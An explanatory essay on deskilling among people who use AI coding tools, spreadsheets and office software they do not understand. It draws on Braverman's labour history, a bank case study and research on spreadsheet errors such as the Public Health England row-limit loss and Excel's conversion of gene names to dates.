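# Deskilling among people who use AI and office software they do not understand

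## What the worry is, and the terms it needs

Deskilling is the loss of skill that follows when a machine, or a new way of dividing up work, takes over something people used to do themselves. People have complained about it for about as long as factories have had machines. Economists apply the word to whole trades, as when an employer brings in equipment that semi-skilled workers can run and stops hiring craftsmen. Doctors and psychologists more often apply it to one person who gets worse at a task from lack of practice.

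A newer version of the worry concerns people who work with computers they do not understand. Anyone who can describe a program in ordinary language can now get one from an AI system, and many who do so could not explain how the program or the operating system under it works. In this practice, which programmers call vibe coding, the user types a request, runs the result to see whether it looks right, and types another request if it doesn't. It is a new kind of end-user programming, in which people whose job is not programming write programs, including spreadsheets.

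A workforce like this may do well for years. The worry is about what happens when something breaks. In Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, the management researcher Janet Frances Rafner warns that deskilling can erode "the expertise of individuals and the capacity of organizations". Getting from the individuals to the organisations takes several steps, and the worry is easier to examine as a chain of four links:

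1. The tool does the work.
2. The user therefore does not learn the skill, or does not keep it.
3. Without the skill, the user cannot detect the tool's faults or repair them.
4. An organisation full of such users becomes brittle, meaning that it performs well in ordinary conditions and fails severely in unusual ones.

Each link can hold or fail separately, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

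People can have a tool do the work and still learn. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* reports that in a trial by the AI company Anthropic, programmers who asked an assistant for explanations did well on a later quiz, while those who relied on delegation (handing over the whole task and accepting the output) did badly.

*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) examined how well unskilled users cope with faults. It surveyed 162 vibe coders: 54 people with no programming background, 54 novices and 54 professionals. All three groups held much the same view of the code's strengths and weaknesses, but they handled the weaknesses differently. The only people who reported never checking the code before use were non-developers, while about 45% of the professionals reported always checking it. Less experienced people also had more trouble understanding the code when errors came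 up, and tended to prompt again instead of looking for the fault. These habits are self-reported, and they can't show that AI took a skill away, because the non-developers had no programming skill to begin with.

Skilled people also miss faults. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a classification of risks, describes operators who become passive supervisors and lose the awareness they would need to spot a problem or step in. Part of that is lost ability, but part may be complacency, which means assuming without checking that an automated system is working correctly. A complacent expert misses the fault because they aren't looking for it, so more training in the task would not obviously help.

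An organisation needs fallback skill, the human ability to do or repair a task when the automated system cannot, but it does not need it in everyone. One good technician within reach can make up for forty colleagues who could not repair anything. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, describes how a firm might still lose this skill. AI output looks like a substitute for human work, so managers conclude that they no longer need the ability behind the work. They hire less and rely more on outside platforms. Checking then falls to fewer people, apprenticeships shrink, and the firm loses tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to write down and that people learn by working, often beside experts. Rohde calls the result a "brittle operating model". The argument draws on other people's studies and offers no new data, but it illustrates how managers alone can make a firm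 brittle by letting the wrong people go, even if no employee's skills have declined.

### Job deskilling, skill erosion and never-skilling

The word "deskilling" covers at least three events, and they call for different remedies.

Job deskilling is the redesign of a job so that it needs less skill and can go to cheaper workers. Harry Braverman made this sense of "deskilling" famous in 1974. For example, a firm has a bookkeeper who records every invoice, matches it to a payment and follows up on discrepancies. The firm buys software to do the matching, and replaces the bookkeeper with two clerks who type in the figures. The bookkeeper, now at another firm or out of work, may be as skilled as ever.

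Skill erosion happens to a person who once had a skill and no longer practises it. A payroll officer who worked out deductions by hand, and then let software do it for ten years, may no longer be able to say whether an odd payslip is right. In The New Atlantis' *Stack Underflow*, a software engineer with over a decade of experience describes taking a coding test for fun. The engineer could have taught the solution but could not write it as working code, and gave up. This is one person's account, but in it the general understanding outlasted the ability to write the code. Workers interviewed for *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) likewise reported getting worse at planning by hand and at checking quality after AI had taken over much of both.

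Never-skilling happens when a newcomer fails to learn a skill because a tool did the work that would have taught it. For example, a trainee accountant whose software has always matched the payments has never had to look for a missing sum, so they have no skill at it to lose.

That last term comes from medicine. In May 2026 a team led from Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore published a Perspective, a kind of opinion article, in *Nature Medicine* about trainees who rely on AI in their formative clinical years and never build the reasoning that independent practice requires. The Next Web wrongly credits the article with coining the word. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) had already defined it, along with deskilling and "mis-skilling" (learning wrong habits from an AI system's errors). *Rethinking AI in clinical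 decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) traces the three words to Berzin and Topol.

The Perspective describes how never-skilling might come about, and Nan Liu, whose team wrote it, explains the routes in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026). Students might never develop the reasoning because the AI system supplies the answer, never learn when to trust an output and when to verify it, or stop monitoring their own thinking. But the team found no direct evidence from medical training that any of this is happening. They base their case on the theory of learning and on early signs from other fields, including programming. Cottingham adds that the few data on AI and clinical skill often conflict.

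A person who has lost a skill and a person who never had it may get the same mark on a single test without AI. Greengrass predicts that retraining would distinguish them, because people relearn forgotten material faster than they learn new material. The difference matters to an employer because a refresher course might be enough for the payroll officer but would probably be wasted on the trainee. Seniority doesn't reliably distinguish the two cases either. An experienced doctor is still a novice at an unfamiliar kind of case, and novices most want the tool's help.

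### What it takes to repair a small program

Suppose a clerk at a medical practice asks an AI system for a program that texts patients the day before their appointments. A program is a set of instructions that a computer carries out in order, and this one is a page or two long. Every weekday at six in the evening, it copies the appointment book into a backup folder, picks out the next day's patients, texts them, and adds a line to a log.

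The appointment book and the log are files, which are named stretches of data on the computer's disk. The program sends texts using a library, which is code that other programmers wrote and that a program can use through a short command. The program runs on an operating system, such as Windows, which starts and stops programs and divides the disk, memory and processor among them. The running copy of the reminder program is a process, which lasts until its instructions run out or an error ends it. The operating system also enforces permissions, the rules about which user accounts may read, change or run which files. The library and the operating system are both abstraction layers, parts of a computer system that people can use through simple commands while the inner workings stay hidden.

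Each backup takes up 400 megabytes because the appointment book includes scanned letters. The disk started with 60 gigabytes free, enough for 150 evenings, or thirty working weeks. On the next evening, there is no space for the new copy and the operating system returns an error. The program has no instruction for handling this, so it stops before sending the texts or writing to the log. The log ends on a Tuesday with no error in it. The clerk finds out some days later, when patients fail to turn up.

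The clerk has operating knowledge, which means knowing which actions make a tool give the wanted result. Finding the cause requires explanatory knowledge, which means knowing why the tool gives that result, well enough to predict and repair its failures. The clerk would need a little explanatory knowledge of every layer.

Because the texts stopped, the natural suspect is the texting. Someone who knows that the library is separate from the program can send a test message through it, see the message arrive, and stop suspecting it. Someone who doesn't know this may spend the afternoon on the phone to the text-message company. Someone who knows what a process is can check the operating system's list of scheduled tasks and see that the program still starts at six but ends seconds later with an error. The program runs the backup before it sends the texts, so a fault in the backup is enough to stop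 everything after it.

The file copy probably failed because the disk is full. The operating system shows no free space and a folder of 150 nearly identical copies. If a colleague had instead changed the permissions on the backup folder so that the program's account could no longer write there, that account could still save a file in other folders where it has permission, but it can't save one anywhere on the disk.

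Even then the repair takes some thought, because deleting the old copies brings the texts back for only another thirty weeks. For a lasting repair, someone has to change the program so that it keeps only the most recent copies and, preferably, sends the texts first. A clerk who knows only that the disk is full might delete the appointment book to free up space.

All of this is basic, and a person could know it without being able to write the program. An experienced technician would probably have checked the free space in the first minute, out of habit. They might struggle to say why, because the habit is tacit knowledge.

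### When not knowing does harm

Office workers were in the clerk's position long before AI. Many used Word and Excel every day without knowing how a computer stores a file. A shortcut, for example, is an icon that holds only a document's location, but double-clicking it opens the document just as double-clicking the document itself does. A typist who copies the shortcut to a letter onto a memory stick and takes it home finds that it opens nothing, because the letter is still on the office computer. The typist wastes an evening, although operating knowledge had been enough every day until then.

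Ignorance of a tool is normal, then, and often harmless. The technician who rescues the reminders very likely could not explain how the disk's electronics arrange the data, and does not need to. How much harm ignorance does depends on how soon someone notices the failure, whether help is available, and what is at stake. The typist's ignorance did little harm because the failure was obvious at once and a colleague could explain it the next morning. The clerk's did more because the program failed silently and the missed appointments mounted up before anybody looked. The same full disk would be a serious matter if the stakes were higher or there were no technician to call.

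AI systems now do much of the technician's work as well. A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human input. As of late 2026, the best agents often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The engineer in The New Atlantis describes colleagues who hardly look at the code any more. They tell an agent what to write, test whether it works, and tell the agent to fix it if it doesn't. An agent with access to the practice's computer could run the reminder program, read the error and find the full disk, quite possibly within minutes. The clerk would still have to notice that the texts had stopped and judge whether the practice needed the files the agent proposed to delete.

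Amateurs have already made repairs this way. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a non-programmer who built an app for managing school trips and fixed its bugs without expert help, although the AI system made significant mistakes. In *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026), a non-developer and a developer removed nearly all the bugs from a medium-complexity app in four rounds of testing, with the non-developer doing about 80% of the work. These are single cases, and the developer's share may have mattered a good deal, but they show that people without programming skill can sometimes fix faults.

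Others have got stuck. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites an analysis of livestreamed sessions in which one user, working with the tools of 2025, pasted 31 error messages in a row into the AI system as prompts. In *Artifical Debt*, a blog post from October 2026, the programmer Brent tells of a cousin who had used AI to build a web app for a basketball club a year earlier. The app stopped working two days before an important game. The cousin had no idea how to fix it, prompting had not helped, and Brent was unwilling to debug an unfamiliar vibe-coded app at such short notice. Brent could only advise the cousin to keep prompting and hope that another agent would manage it. Unlike the people in the two app-building projects, who were making new programs and had time to test and try again, the cousin had to fix a year-old program before a deadline, with nobody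 else to ask.

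## How clerical work and programming were divided into routine and expert jobs

Offices began separating the people who understand a computer system from the people who only use it long before AI could write programs. The best-known explanation is from the Marxist political economist Harry Braverman, who argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that employers divide jobs this way deliberately because it makes labour cheaper and easier to control.

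### Braverman's argument

Braverman starts from Frederick Taylor, an engineer who began studying work in American steel mills in the 1880s. As a foreman at the Midvale Steel Company, Taylor reckoned that the workmen together had ten times his own knowledge and skill. They settled among themselves how fast each job should go, and the managers knew too little to argue. Taylor's remedy was "scientific management", which Braverman breaks into three steps:

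1. Managers collect what the workers know and turn it into rules.
2. They move the planning out of the workshop and into an office, so that workers no longer decide how to do the job.
3. They use the knowledge that only they now have to control each step of the work, often through written instructions prepared a day ahead.

Machinists shaping metal on a lathe used to choose the cutting tool, the depth of the cut, the speed and other variables, twelve in all by Taylor's count. Over 26 years, Taylor ran between 30,000 and 50,000 tests and reduced the results to a kind of slide rule that gave the best combination for each step. His machinists then had to follow instructions based on the tests, regardless of their own experience.

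Braverman calls the second step the separation of conception from execution. It saves money through what he calls the Babbage principle, after the nineteenth-century mathematician Charles Babbage. If only a tenth of a job needs a skilled person, an employer who splits the job can pay skilled wages for that tenth and lower wages for the rest. Taylor wrote openly that his system would not reach its full potential until men "of smaller calibre and attainments" ran almost all the machines.

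This is job deskilling. The new workers have operating knowledge, while the planning office staff have the explanatory knowledge. Braverman describes the workers as following instructions "without comprehension of the underlying technical reasoning or data", a description that also fits the clerk with the reminder program.

### From the bookkeeper to the keypunch operator

Braverman thought office work was divided in the same way. In the 1940s and early 1950s, firms processed their data on punched cards, using separate machines to sort, collate and tabulate them. Installations were small, and one worker learned to use all the machines and programmed each by wiring a panel. Programming was then the highest skill in a job that covered all the machines.

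When computers arrived, employers split data-processing work into ranks. Systems analysts, at the top, worked out how data should move through the office and designed systems to handle it. Programmers turned the designs into instructions, although by the 1970s many were really coders, who had a few months' training and translated someone else's detailed plan into computer language. Operators ran the machines according to fixed rules. Keypunch operators, the lowest-ranked and largest group, typed data onto cards. They could learn the job in a week or two and work at a satisfactory speed within six months.

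Few people climbed this ladder. Employers recruited analysts and programmers from outside, and keypunch operators tended to remain keypunch operators. Unlike the older trade, the new arrangement did not teach people the whole system on their way up. Bookkeepers, who had also known a whole system, were declining in number. One bank cut its bookkeeping staff from 600 to 150 within eighteen months of installing electronic bookkeeping machines, while its data-processing staff grew to 122.

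Firms divided secretarial work next. In the early 1970s they began setting up "word processing centers", where a pool of typists typed letters that managers had dictated over the telephone into a recorder. A separate centre did the filing and answered the phones. In Germany, where firms had taken the idea furthest, managers sometimes picked numbered paragraphs from a book of stock clauses instead of dictating, and an automatic typewriter typed them out. A trade magazine listed as one of the benefits that everyone involved needed less training. Braverman points out that "everyone" included the person sending the letter, who no longer had to be able to write a clear paragraph.

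Braverman also expected clerks in such an office to handle errors and special cases badly, because managers had deliberately removed the necessary information and training from their jobs. The modern office would therefore work well only "within its routine limits". Braverman presents this as an inevitable result of dividing the work.

### Whether the same thing happened to programmers

The sociologist Philip Kraft thought programmers would be deskilled next, but noticed that programming was hard to learn and that most managers, even former programmers, could not tell a good program from a bad one. Managers therefore had to take what the programmer offered, as Kraft wrote in *Pushing Professionalism* (1974). Employers were already dividing programming into ranked jobs and presenting the ranks as a career, but programmers still largely decided how to do their own work.

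Three years later, in the book *Programmers and Managers*, Kraft argued that the managers were succeeding, mainly through structured programming, a style that limits programmers to a few standard ways of arranging instructions, such as repeating a step or choosing between two. Kraft was equally suspicious of ready-made program modules, which reduce how much new code programmers have to write.

Edsger Dijkstra, a computer scientist who had done much to develop structured programming, complained in *A book review* (Dijkstra, 1978) that the book gave almost no evidence for its thesis. He explained the same changes differently, arguing that machines had taken over the clerical tedium of programming and left the parts that were never routine, while society wanted computers to do more ambitious things. He accepted that some older programmers with little formal training might lose their jobs, but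 only because the work had become too hard for them.

Later events mostly favoured Dijkstra. *The Plot to Deskill Software Engineering*, a retrospective column published in Communications of the ACM some three decades later, notes that Kraft interviewed programmers and managers, but finds that most of the predictions failed. Software grew more complex, and maintenance, the work of repairing and updating existing programs, never became the controllable routine that Kraft expected. The rules of structured programming survive in nearly every modern programming language, although the column says the idea has largely disappeared and counts that against Kraft. Their survival is stronger evidence against Kraft's theory, because programmers almost everywhere adopted the method that was supposed to deskill them, and their work still got harder.

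Kraft's claim about motives has better support. The historians Ensmenger and Aspray argue that high-level programming languages and structured programming both reflect companies' worries about finding, training and managing programmers. Firms probably wanted programmers who were easier to replace. But the methods they got made any given program easier to write, and firms used them to attempt bigger programs.

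### One technology on two floors of a bank

Clerical work supported Braverman's deskilling thesis better than programming did, but the sociologist Paul Attewell still challenged it. In *The Deskilling Controversy* (1987), he criticised the thesis's theory, evidence and methods, and used the computerisation of clerical work to show where the methods were weak. According to Crowston and Bolici's *Deskilling and upskilling with generative AI systems*, Attewell and James Rule had reported both deskilling and upgrading in 1984, and had warned that it was difficult to tell which predominated.

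Researchers mean different things by skill. Some rank jobs by how complex they are. Others count crossing a crowded room as highly skilled, because people do it without thinking but it would be hard to program a machine to do it. One way around this is to follow particular tasks through a single workplace. *Upstairs, Downstairs*, by the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002), does this at a large American bank, called Cabot Bank in the paper. In 1994 the bank installed cameras that photographed every cheque and software that read the amounts. Two departments in the same building used the new system.

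The downstairs department handled ordinary deposits, 2.8 million cheques a day. Before the department used software to read the amounts, a "proof machine operator" dealt with a bundle of cheques from start to finish. The operator removed the staples, keyed in the amounts, added them up and, if the total did not match the deposit slip, looked for the mistake. By 1999, the software read about 57% of the amounts. The managers used a template from the equipment's vendor to split the remaining work into three jobs.

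The upstairs department handled exceptions, such as overdrafts, orders to stop a payment, and large cheques whose signatures had to be checked. Before the cameras arrived, each clerk there dealt with only one kind of exception, and a manager recalled that "people checked their brains at the door". If a customer wrote a large cheque without the money to cover it and then stopped payment, three clerks might have to find the same piece of paper, and each would see only part of the problem. The bank sometimes charged such customers two fees by mistake. Braverman expected divided work to cause this kind of trouble with special cases.

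The vice-president in charge wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs", and the managers asked the clerks what to change. The clerks wanted to divide the work by customer, so that one person would handle every exception on an account, and they did so after 80 hours of training. The number of clerks needed for 65,000 exceptions a day fell from 650 to 530 before the cameras were in use, and to 470 a year after they arrived.

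| Floor | Job | Main task | Hourly pay, in 1998 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstairs, before | Proof machine operator | The whole bundle of cheques | $10.03 |
| Downstairs, after | Cheque preparer | Removing staples, turning cheques the right way | $9.51 |
| Downstairs, after | Keyer | Typing amounts the software could not read | $10 plus a bonus for speed and accuracy |
| Downstairs, after | Image balancer | Finding out why a deposit did not add up | $11.00 |
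| Upstairs, before | Exceptions clerk | One kind of exception | $10.64 |
| Upstairs, after | Exceptions clerk | All exceptions for a group of accounts | $13.50 |

The technology did not determine how the bank would divide the work upstairs, since some other banks bought cheque imaging and kept their exceptions jobs narrow. But the managers had practical reasons for their choices. Once a cheque was an image, passing it from one worker to another cost almost nothing, which made it cheaper to split the work downstairs. Upstairs, several exceptions often had a single cause, so it was more efficient for one person to handle them all.

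The figures cover only one bank and came from its managers, although workers' memories of their wages agreed with them. Still, they are enough to show that dividing the work further is one option among several. Even the downstairs floor only partly fits Braverman's account, since the image balancers earned about 10% more than the proof machine operators had.

The Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), the economists' plainer account of the same study, also describes the drawbacks of creating the better jobs. People with only a high-school education had held almost all of the 180 positions that were cut upstairs, though the bank made the cuts through normal turnover. Training gave the remaining clerks the computer skills they needed, but many managers found it hard to teach them to "see the whole picture".

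### Why average skill can rise while some jobs lose it

Computers can raise skill in an office by one measure and lower it by another. People who think computers raise skill usually count how many workers hold each kind of job, while those who think computers lower it usually look at what has happened within a particular job.

Suppose a firm employs 100 clerks, whose job takes 12 months to learn, and 10 analysts, whose job takes 48. The average job takes about 15 months to learn. The firm then installs a system that does the difficult part of the clerks' work. It now needs only 40 clerks, whose job takes 3 months to learn, and it hires 10 more analysts. The average rises to 18 months, although the clerks' training time has fallen by three quarters. The average no longer includes the 60 clerks who left.

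Something similar happened downstairs at Cabot Bank, where the share of staff with more than a high-school education rose, largely because machines replaced less-educated workers while the managers stayed.

The average does not measure how well a firm can cope with a breakdown. The invented firm has twice as many people who might be able to repair the system, so it could well be safer than before. But its clerks can do less for themselves while they wait for an analyst, and the clerk's job, which takes three months to learn, is poor preparation for the analyst's, which takes four years.

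### Managing agents and checking their work

In 2026 the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport applied Braverman's argument to coding agents in *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling*. He was responding to Boris Cherny, who created the agent Claude Code at Anthropic and had described running five copies of it at once, moving between them to give instructions and check the results. Newport argued that managing agents takes much less skill than writing good code from scratch. He warned that if programming turned into managing agents, there would be fewer and worse-paid jobs and less stable software.

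Newport offers no measurements, and Cherny is a poor example of a deskilled worker because he is a senior engineer who can judge the code that the agents write. The comparison with Braverman also fits only partly. The keypunch operator carried out work that somebody else had planned, whereas a programmer with five agents hands over the execution and keeps at least some of the planning, which can be hard. One of Newport's readers suggested that anyone who thinks it is easy to specify an application rigorously should try it for a couple of days. But as agents take over more of the planning, the programmer's job increasingly becomes checking, and Newport's claim then depends on how much skill checking takes.

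Whether AI deskills work depends on the task. *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems* (Crowston and Bolici, 2025) proposes a model in which a person working with an AI system can use skill in writing the input, judging the output and editing it. Where the input is fixed and the output is easy to judge and needs little editing, experts cannot use their expertise, so novices catch up. Crowston and Bolici call this a levelling effect and count it as deskilling, because an employer can get the same work from a less skilled person. Where judging or editing is difficult, experts keep their lead, or even extend it in what Crowston and Bolici call a multiplier effect.

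The reviewed studies fit this fairly well. In one, an AI system read customer-service chats and suggested documents that might solve the customer's problem. Novice and low-skilled agents resolved 34% more issues an hour, while the most experienced gained almost nothing. In another, 50 non-programmers used an AI system to build a copy of a web page, and they could see whether it looked right. 95% of them finished in about the same time as professionals.

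A system that proposed billing codes for medical records helped experienced workers more than beginners, because they were faster at weeding out the wrong codes. A system that rated mutual funds made junior analysts' written explanations less coherent, because the analysts could not fit the ratings into their own reasoning. An AI system can also raise the skill a job needs by taking over the easy part. When one system made the first calls to possible credit-card customers, human agents were left with the selling, and the best of them were 2.8 times as likely to make a sale as the worst. Crowston and Bolici expected skill in prompting to matter too, but found no study in which it gave experienced workers an advantage.

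The evidence is thin because it comes from about a dozen studies of systems that are now at least two years old. It also mostly measures performance on ordinary tasks, and a novice who has caught up on those may still not know what to do when something unfamiliar happens. Crowston and Bolici themselves ask who will learn the answers to new questions if no experts are doing the work. The reminder program fits both of their categories. Anyone can see whether a test message arrives, so on an ordinary evening the clerk can judge the program as well as a programmer could. But it takes expertise to judge from the code what the program will do when the disk is full.

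### Harder work for less pay

Translators have already gone through a similar change. As machine translation improved, much of their work became post-editing, or correcting a machine's draft. Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, notes that this can take more care than translating from scratch, because a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning is easy to miss. In Crowston and Bolici's terms, post-editing is a job that rewards expertise, but translation agencies price it at a discount.

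Rajpal thinks the same thing is now happening to freelance writers and programmers. Clients use an AI system for routine work, find faults in the result, and hire a freelancer to correct it for less than they used to pay for original work. The evidence comes from interviews in an unfinished study, and the paper is mainly an argument, so it doesn't show how common the practice is. Rajpal also argues that finding a bug that looks like correct code can take a more senior programmer than writing the same function.

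Harder work can pay less, because employers don't pay for difficulty as such. At Cabot Bank the best keyers, who typed very fast, earned up to $13.50 an hour, while the image balancers, who had to solve problems, earned $11. The best keyers earned more because good keyers were scarcer. Demand for freelance writing and coding has fallen since ChatGPT appeared, so freelancers have become less scarce relative to the work on offer.

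A client who already has a draft that looks finished is likely to think correcting it is a small job. Careful and careless checks may produce almost the same document, and a client who could tell the difference would have less need of a checker. In 1974 Kraft thought this sort of ignorance protected programmers. But a manager then had no program until the programmer delivered one, whereas today's client starts with a draft and can use it as it is.

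Buyers also seem to pay less for work because AI was involved. Rajpal cites research in which people did this even when the quality was the same, because they thought the work had taken less effort. Salaried staff can be undervalued too, since managers tend to underestimate the expertise that their employees' work requires, according to Crowston and Bolici. But freelancers have less protection than most workers. Those who work online have no equivalent of the professional associations that published guidance on rates for translators.

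## Spreadsheets: programs written by office workers who were not taught to program

Spreadsheets undid part of the division of labour that Braverman described. An accountant in the early 1970s who wanted a computer to do a new calculation needed a programmer. After VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet for personal computers, went on sale in 1979, the accountant could type in the calculation and see the answer at once. The same person once again planned the work and did it, and had also become a programmer, usually without thinking of it that way. *The Future of Spreadsheets in the Big Data Era* (2018) describes spreadsheets as the most common form of end-user programming, one that has let many millions of people build complex calculations.

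### Why a spreadsheet is a program

A program needs places to keep values, which programmers call variables, and instructions for working out new values from them. In a spreadsheet the cells are the variables and the formulas are the instructions. Suppose an office manager keeps the weekly payroll for twenty people, one to a row, with their hours in column B and their hourly rates in column C. In cell D2 the manager types:

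`=IF(B2>40, 40*C2+(B2-40)*C2*1.5, B2*C2)`

This formula calculates pay at time and a half for any hours over forty, and otherwise multiplies the hours by the rate. The manager copies it down to row 21 and types `=SUM(D2:D21)` elsewhere on the sheet for the total. If someone's hours change, Excel recalculates every cell that depends on them. A programmer would write much the same thing in a conventional language, using a condition, a step that repeats for each employee, and a running total.

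The programmer would probably also test it by entering 39, 40 and 41 hours and comparing the results with pay worked out by hand. The manager is more likely to look at the total and check that it seems about right. Then the firm hires a twenty-first person, and the manager adds them in row 22. That person's pay may be correct, but the total still leaves out row 22. If everyone earns about the same, the total is now less than 5% too low, which is easy to miss.

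Spreadsheet authors can see results as they build, which *Detecting Errors in Spreadsheets* (2008) gives as one reason they work differently from programmers. It probably also makes them less likely to test. Trying out a conventional program is a separate step, because the program does nothing until somebody runs it, but a spreadsheet produces numbers while it is being built, so there is no obvious point at which it is finished but untried.

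People who write spreadsheets also have other jobs to do. *Spreadsheet Guardian* (2016), which proposes a way to protect spreadsheets from errors as people change them, describes the typical spreadsheet author as an expert in some other field who will not learn programming unless convinced that it helps with a particular task. *Investigating the Potential of Test-Driven Development for Spreadsheet Engineering* (2008) notes that such people follow almost none of the software industry's standard practices.

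### How often spreadsheets are wrong

Raymond Panko, a business professor at the University of Hawaii, has collected research on spreadsheet errors for decades. His 2016 paper, *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, brings together 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people, working alone, built spreadsheets for a set task. On average, 3.9% of their cells were wrong.

When a result depends on many formulas, even a low error rate per formula can make an error likely. If each formula has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the rest, two are both right with probability 0.99 × 0.99, and a hundred are all right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one error in a hundred formulas is therefore about 63%. At Panko's average of 3.9%, that chance is 98%, and even at one error in a thousand formulas it is nearly 10%.

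Formulas in a real workbook are not independent. The twenty copies of the overtime formula will mostly be right or wrong together, so they count more like one formula than like twenty. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) summarises a study of 50 working spreadsheets in which a single mistake affected about ten cells on average. But real workbooks also have far more than a hundred formulas. Panko cites a count of 65,806 spreadsheets on the servers of two organisations, which averaged more than 4,000 formulas each. If people had written only one in ten of those separately, the average spreadsheet would still have more than 400 separately written formulas.

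Inspections of working spreadsheets roughly match the arithmetic. Inspectors spent several days on each of the 85 spreadsheets Panko lists and found errors in 94% of them. The share among all spreadsheets may well be lower, because most of the inspectors were commercial auditors, and firms probably pay for days of an auditor's time only when a spreadsheet is large or already worries them. Many of the errors are also small. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports that auditors often find errors big enough to affect a decision, but find "show stopper" errors in only about 5% of spreadsheets.

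Professional programmers make mistakes at nearly the same rate as office workers who build spreadsheets, so lack of training does not seem to explain all the errors. In four large collections of commercial code, covering about 10,000 inspections, between 1.9% and 3.7% of lines were wrong. Experience with spreadsheets doesn't help much. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), an earlier review by Panko, describes an experiment that compared undergraduates, business students with little or no experience of building spreadsheets, and business students with at least 250 hours of it. Their error rates did not differ significantly.

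Professional programmers differ from office workers more in how they check a program after writing it. One person reading through a piece of code finds only 20% to 40% of the errors, so software firms that inspect code do it in teams of three or more. People do somewhat better with spreadsheets, finding about 60% of errors on average across nine experiments, but the rate depends heavily on the kind of error. In one of the nine, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 planted errors. Fewer than one in ten developers noticed the three hardest, and nobody found all 14.

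Having two people build a spreadsheet together reduces the number of errors, but the spreadsheet is still likely to contain one. In a 1997 experiment, students working alone got 5.6% of cells wrong and pairs got 3.8% wrong, about a third fewer. But 79% of the spreadsheets built alone had at least one error, as did 78% of those built in pairs.

Most people who build spreadsheets are overconfident about the accuracy of their own work. According to Panko, every study that has looked for this overconfidence has found it. His explanation is that people remember the errors they caught and have no way of counting the ones they missed. Someone who has just fixed three mistakes feels thorough and sees little reason to spend a day on testing, even though those mistakes suggest there may be more.

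### Three failures

In autumn 2020 Public Health England (PHE), which collected England's COVID-19 test results, received lists of positive cases from commercial laboratories as plain text files. An automatic process copied the lists into Excel templates, and the data then went to contact tracers. According to the BBC's *Excel*, PHE's developers had set up the templates in XLS, a file format that dates from 1987 and that Microsoft replaced in 2007. An XLS sheet holds 65,536 rows. Each case took up several rows, so a template was full after about 1,400 cases. The process left off the rest, losing 15,841 cases between 25 September and 2 October.

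Patients still got their results, but the tracers did not know about these patients and so did not warn the people the patients had met. The fault is much like the one that stopped the clerk's appointment reminders when the disk filled up. In both cases space ran out, and nobody had written the program to handle that.

The developers either did not know about the row limit or did not think of it. The newer format would have held sixteen times as many cases. Because developers made the mistake, it is a poor example of untrained people writing programs. ICAEW, a British accountants' institute, complained in 2021 that PHE had never published the full details, and suspected that the real cause was managers who had not put proper checks in place. Someone who knew nothing about file formats could have compared the number of cases going into the templates with the number coming out.

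Researchers disagree about how much harm the loss did. In *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, Fetzer and Graeber (2020) compared 315 English districts, some of which had, by chance, lost many more cases than others. Infections and then deaths rose faster in the districts that had lost more. Fetzer and Graeber estimated that the error led to 127,000 to 185,000 extra infections and 1,500 to 2,000 extra deaths, but advised against taking these figures at face value. In the published version, *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2021), they still concluded that the error had caused more illness and death.

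Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, compared 15,285 people whose records had been lost with 43,742 whose records had not. Tracing took three days longer on average when the record was lost. Of the people outside the household who met someone infected by a person whose record was lost, 7.9% caught the virus, against 5.9% in the comparison group. Hospital admissions and deaths did not differ detectably between the two groups.

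The second study makes the higher estimate hard to believe. Among the roughly 40,000 contacts Findlater and colleagues linked to the lost cases, eleven died. If the error killed 1,500 people, nearly all of them must have been further down the chain of infection, or people nobody had named to the tracers. This is possible, because infections multiply down a chain and the researchers could not count contacts they had no record of. But infections were already rising that September, faster in some regions than in others, and Findlater and colleagues think Fetzer and Graeber may have attributed some of that rise to the error.

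Excel has corrupted geneticists' data by converting gene names to dates. Several human genes had names like *SEPT1* and *MARCH1*. A researcher who types *MARCH1* into a cell, or just opens a text file containing it in Excel, gets 1 March. *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021) checked 11,117 genomics papers from 2014 to 2020 that came with gene lists in Excel files, and found at least one mangled name in 3,436 of them, or 30.9%.

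Here the users lacked explanatory knowledge of how Excel handles dates. Excel stores a date as the number of days since the start of 1900 and only displays it as a date. Someone who notices "1-Mar" in a column of genes and tries to fix it by changing the cell's format to text gets a five-digit number, such as 42430 for 1 March 2016, because Excel has not kept the original name. Formatting the cells as text *before* pasting in the names would have preserved them. About 16% of the damaged files that Abeysooriya and colleagues examined more closely contained five-digit numbers, so quite a few researchers may have tried this repair and made things worse.

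Telling people about the problem did not fix it. In 2016 *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* reported mangled names in 19.6% of papers with Excel gene lists, and the news spread widely. Abeysooriya and colleagues expected fewer errors after that, but the share was 29.8% in 2016 and 31.4% in 2020. Their figures are higher than the 19.6% partly because they searched more journals and looked for the five-digit numbers as well. Excel converted names without warning, and users could not switch the conversion off. The committee that names human genes eventually renamed affected genes to avoid the conversion, so *MARCH1* is now *MARCHF1*. In a small check of files published in June 2022, *Gene Updater* still found date errors in 28 of 81.

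Some scientists have argued that these errors are of little consequence, and one or two wrong names in a list of thousands seldom change a paper's conclusions. But Abeysooriya and colleagues argue that if a third of papers contain an error that anyone can recognise on sight, the same files may also contain errors that are impossible to spot by looking.

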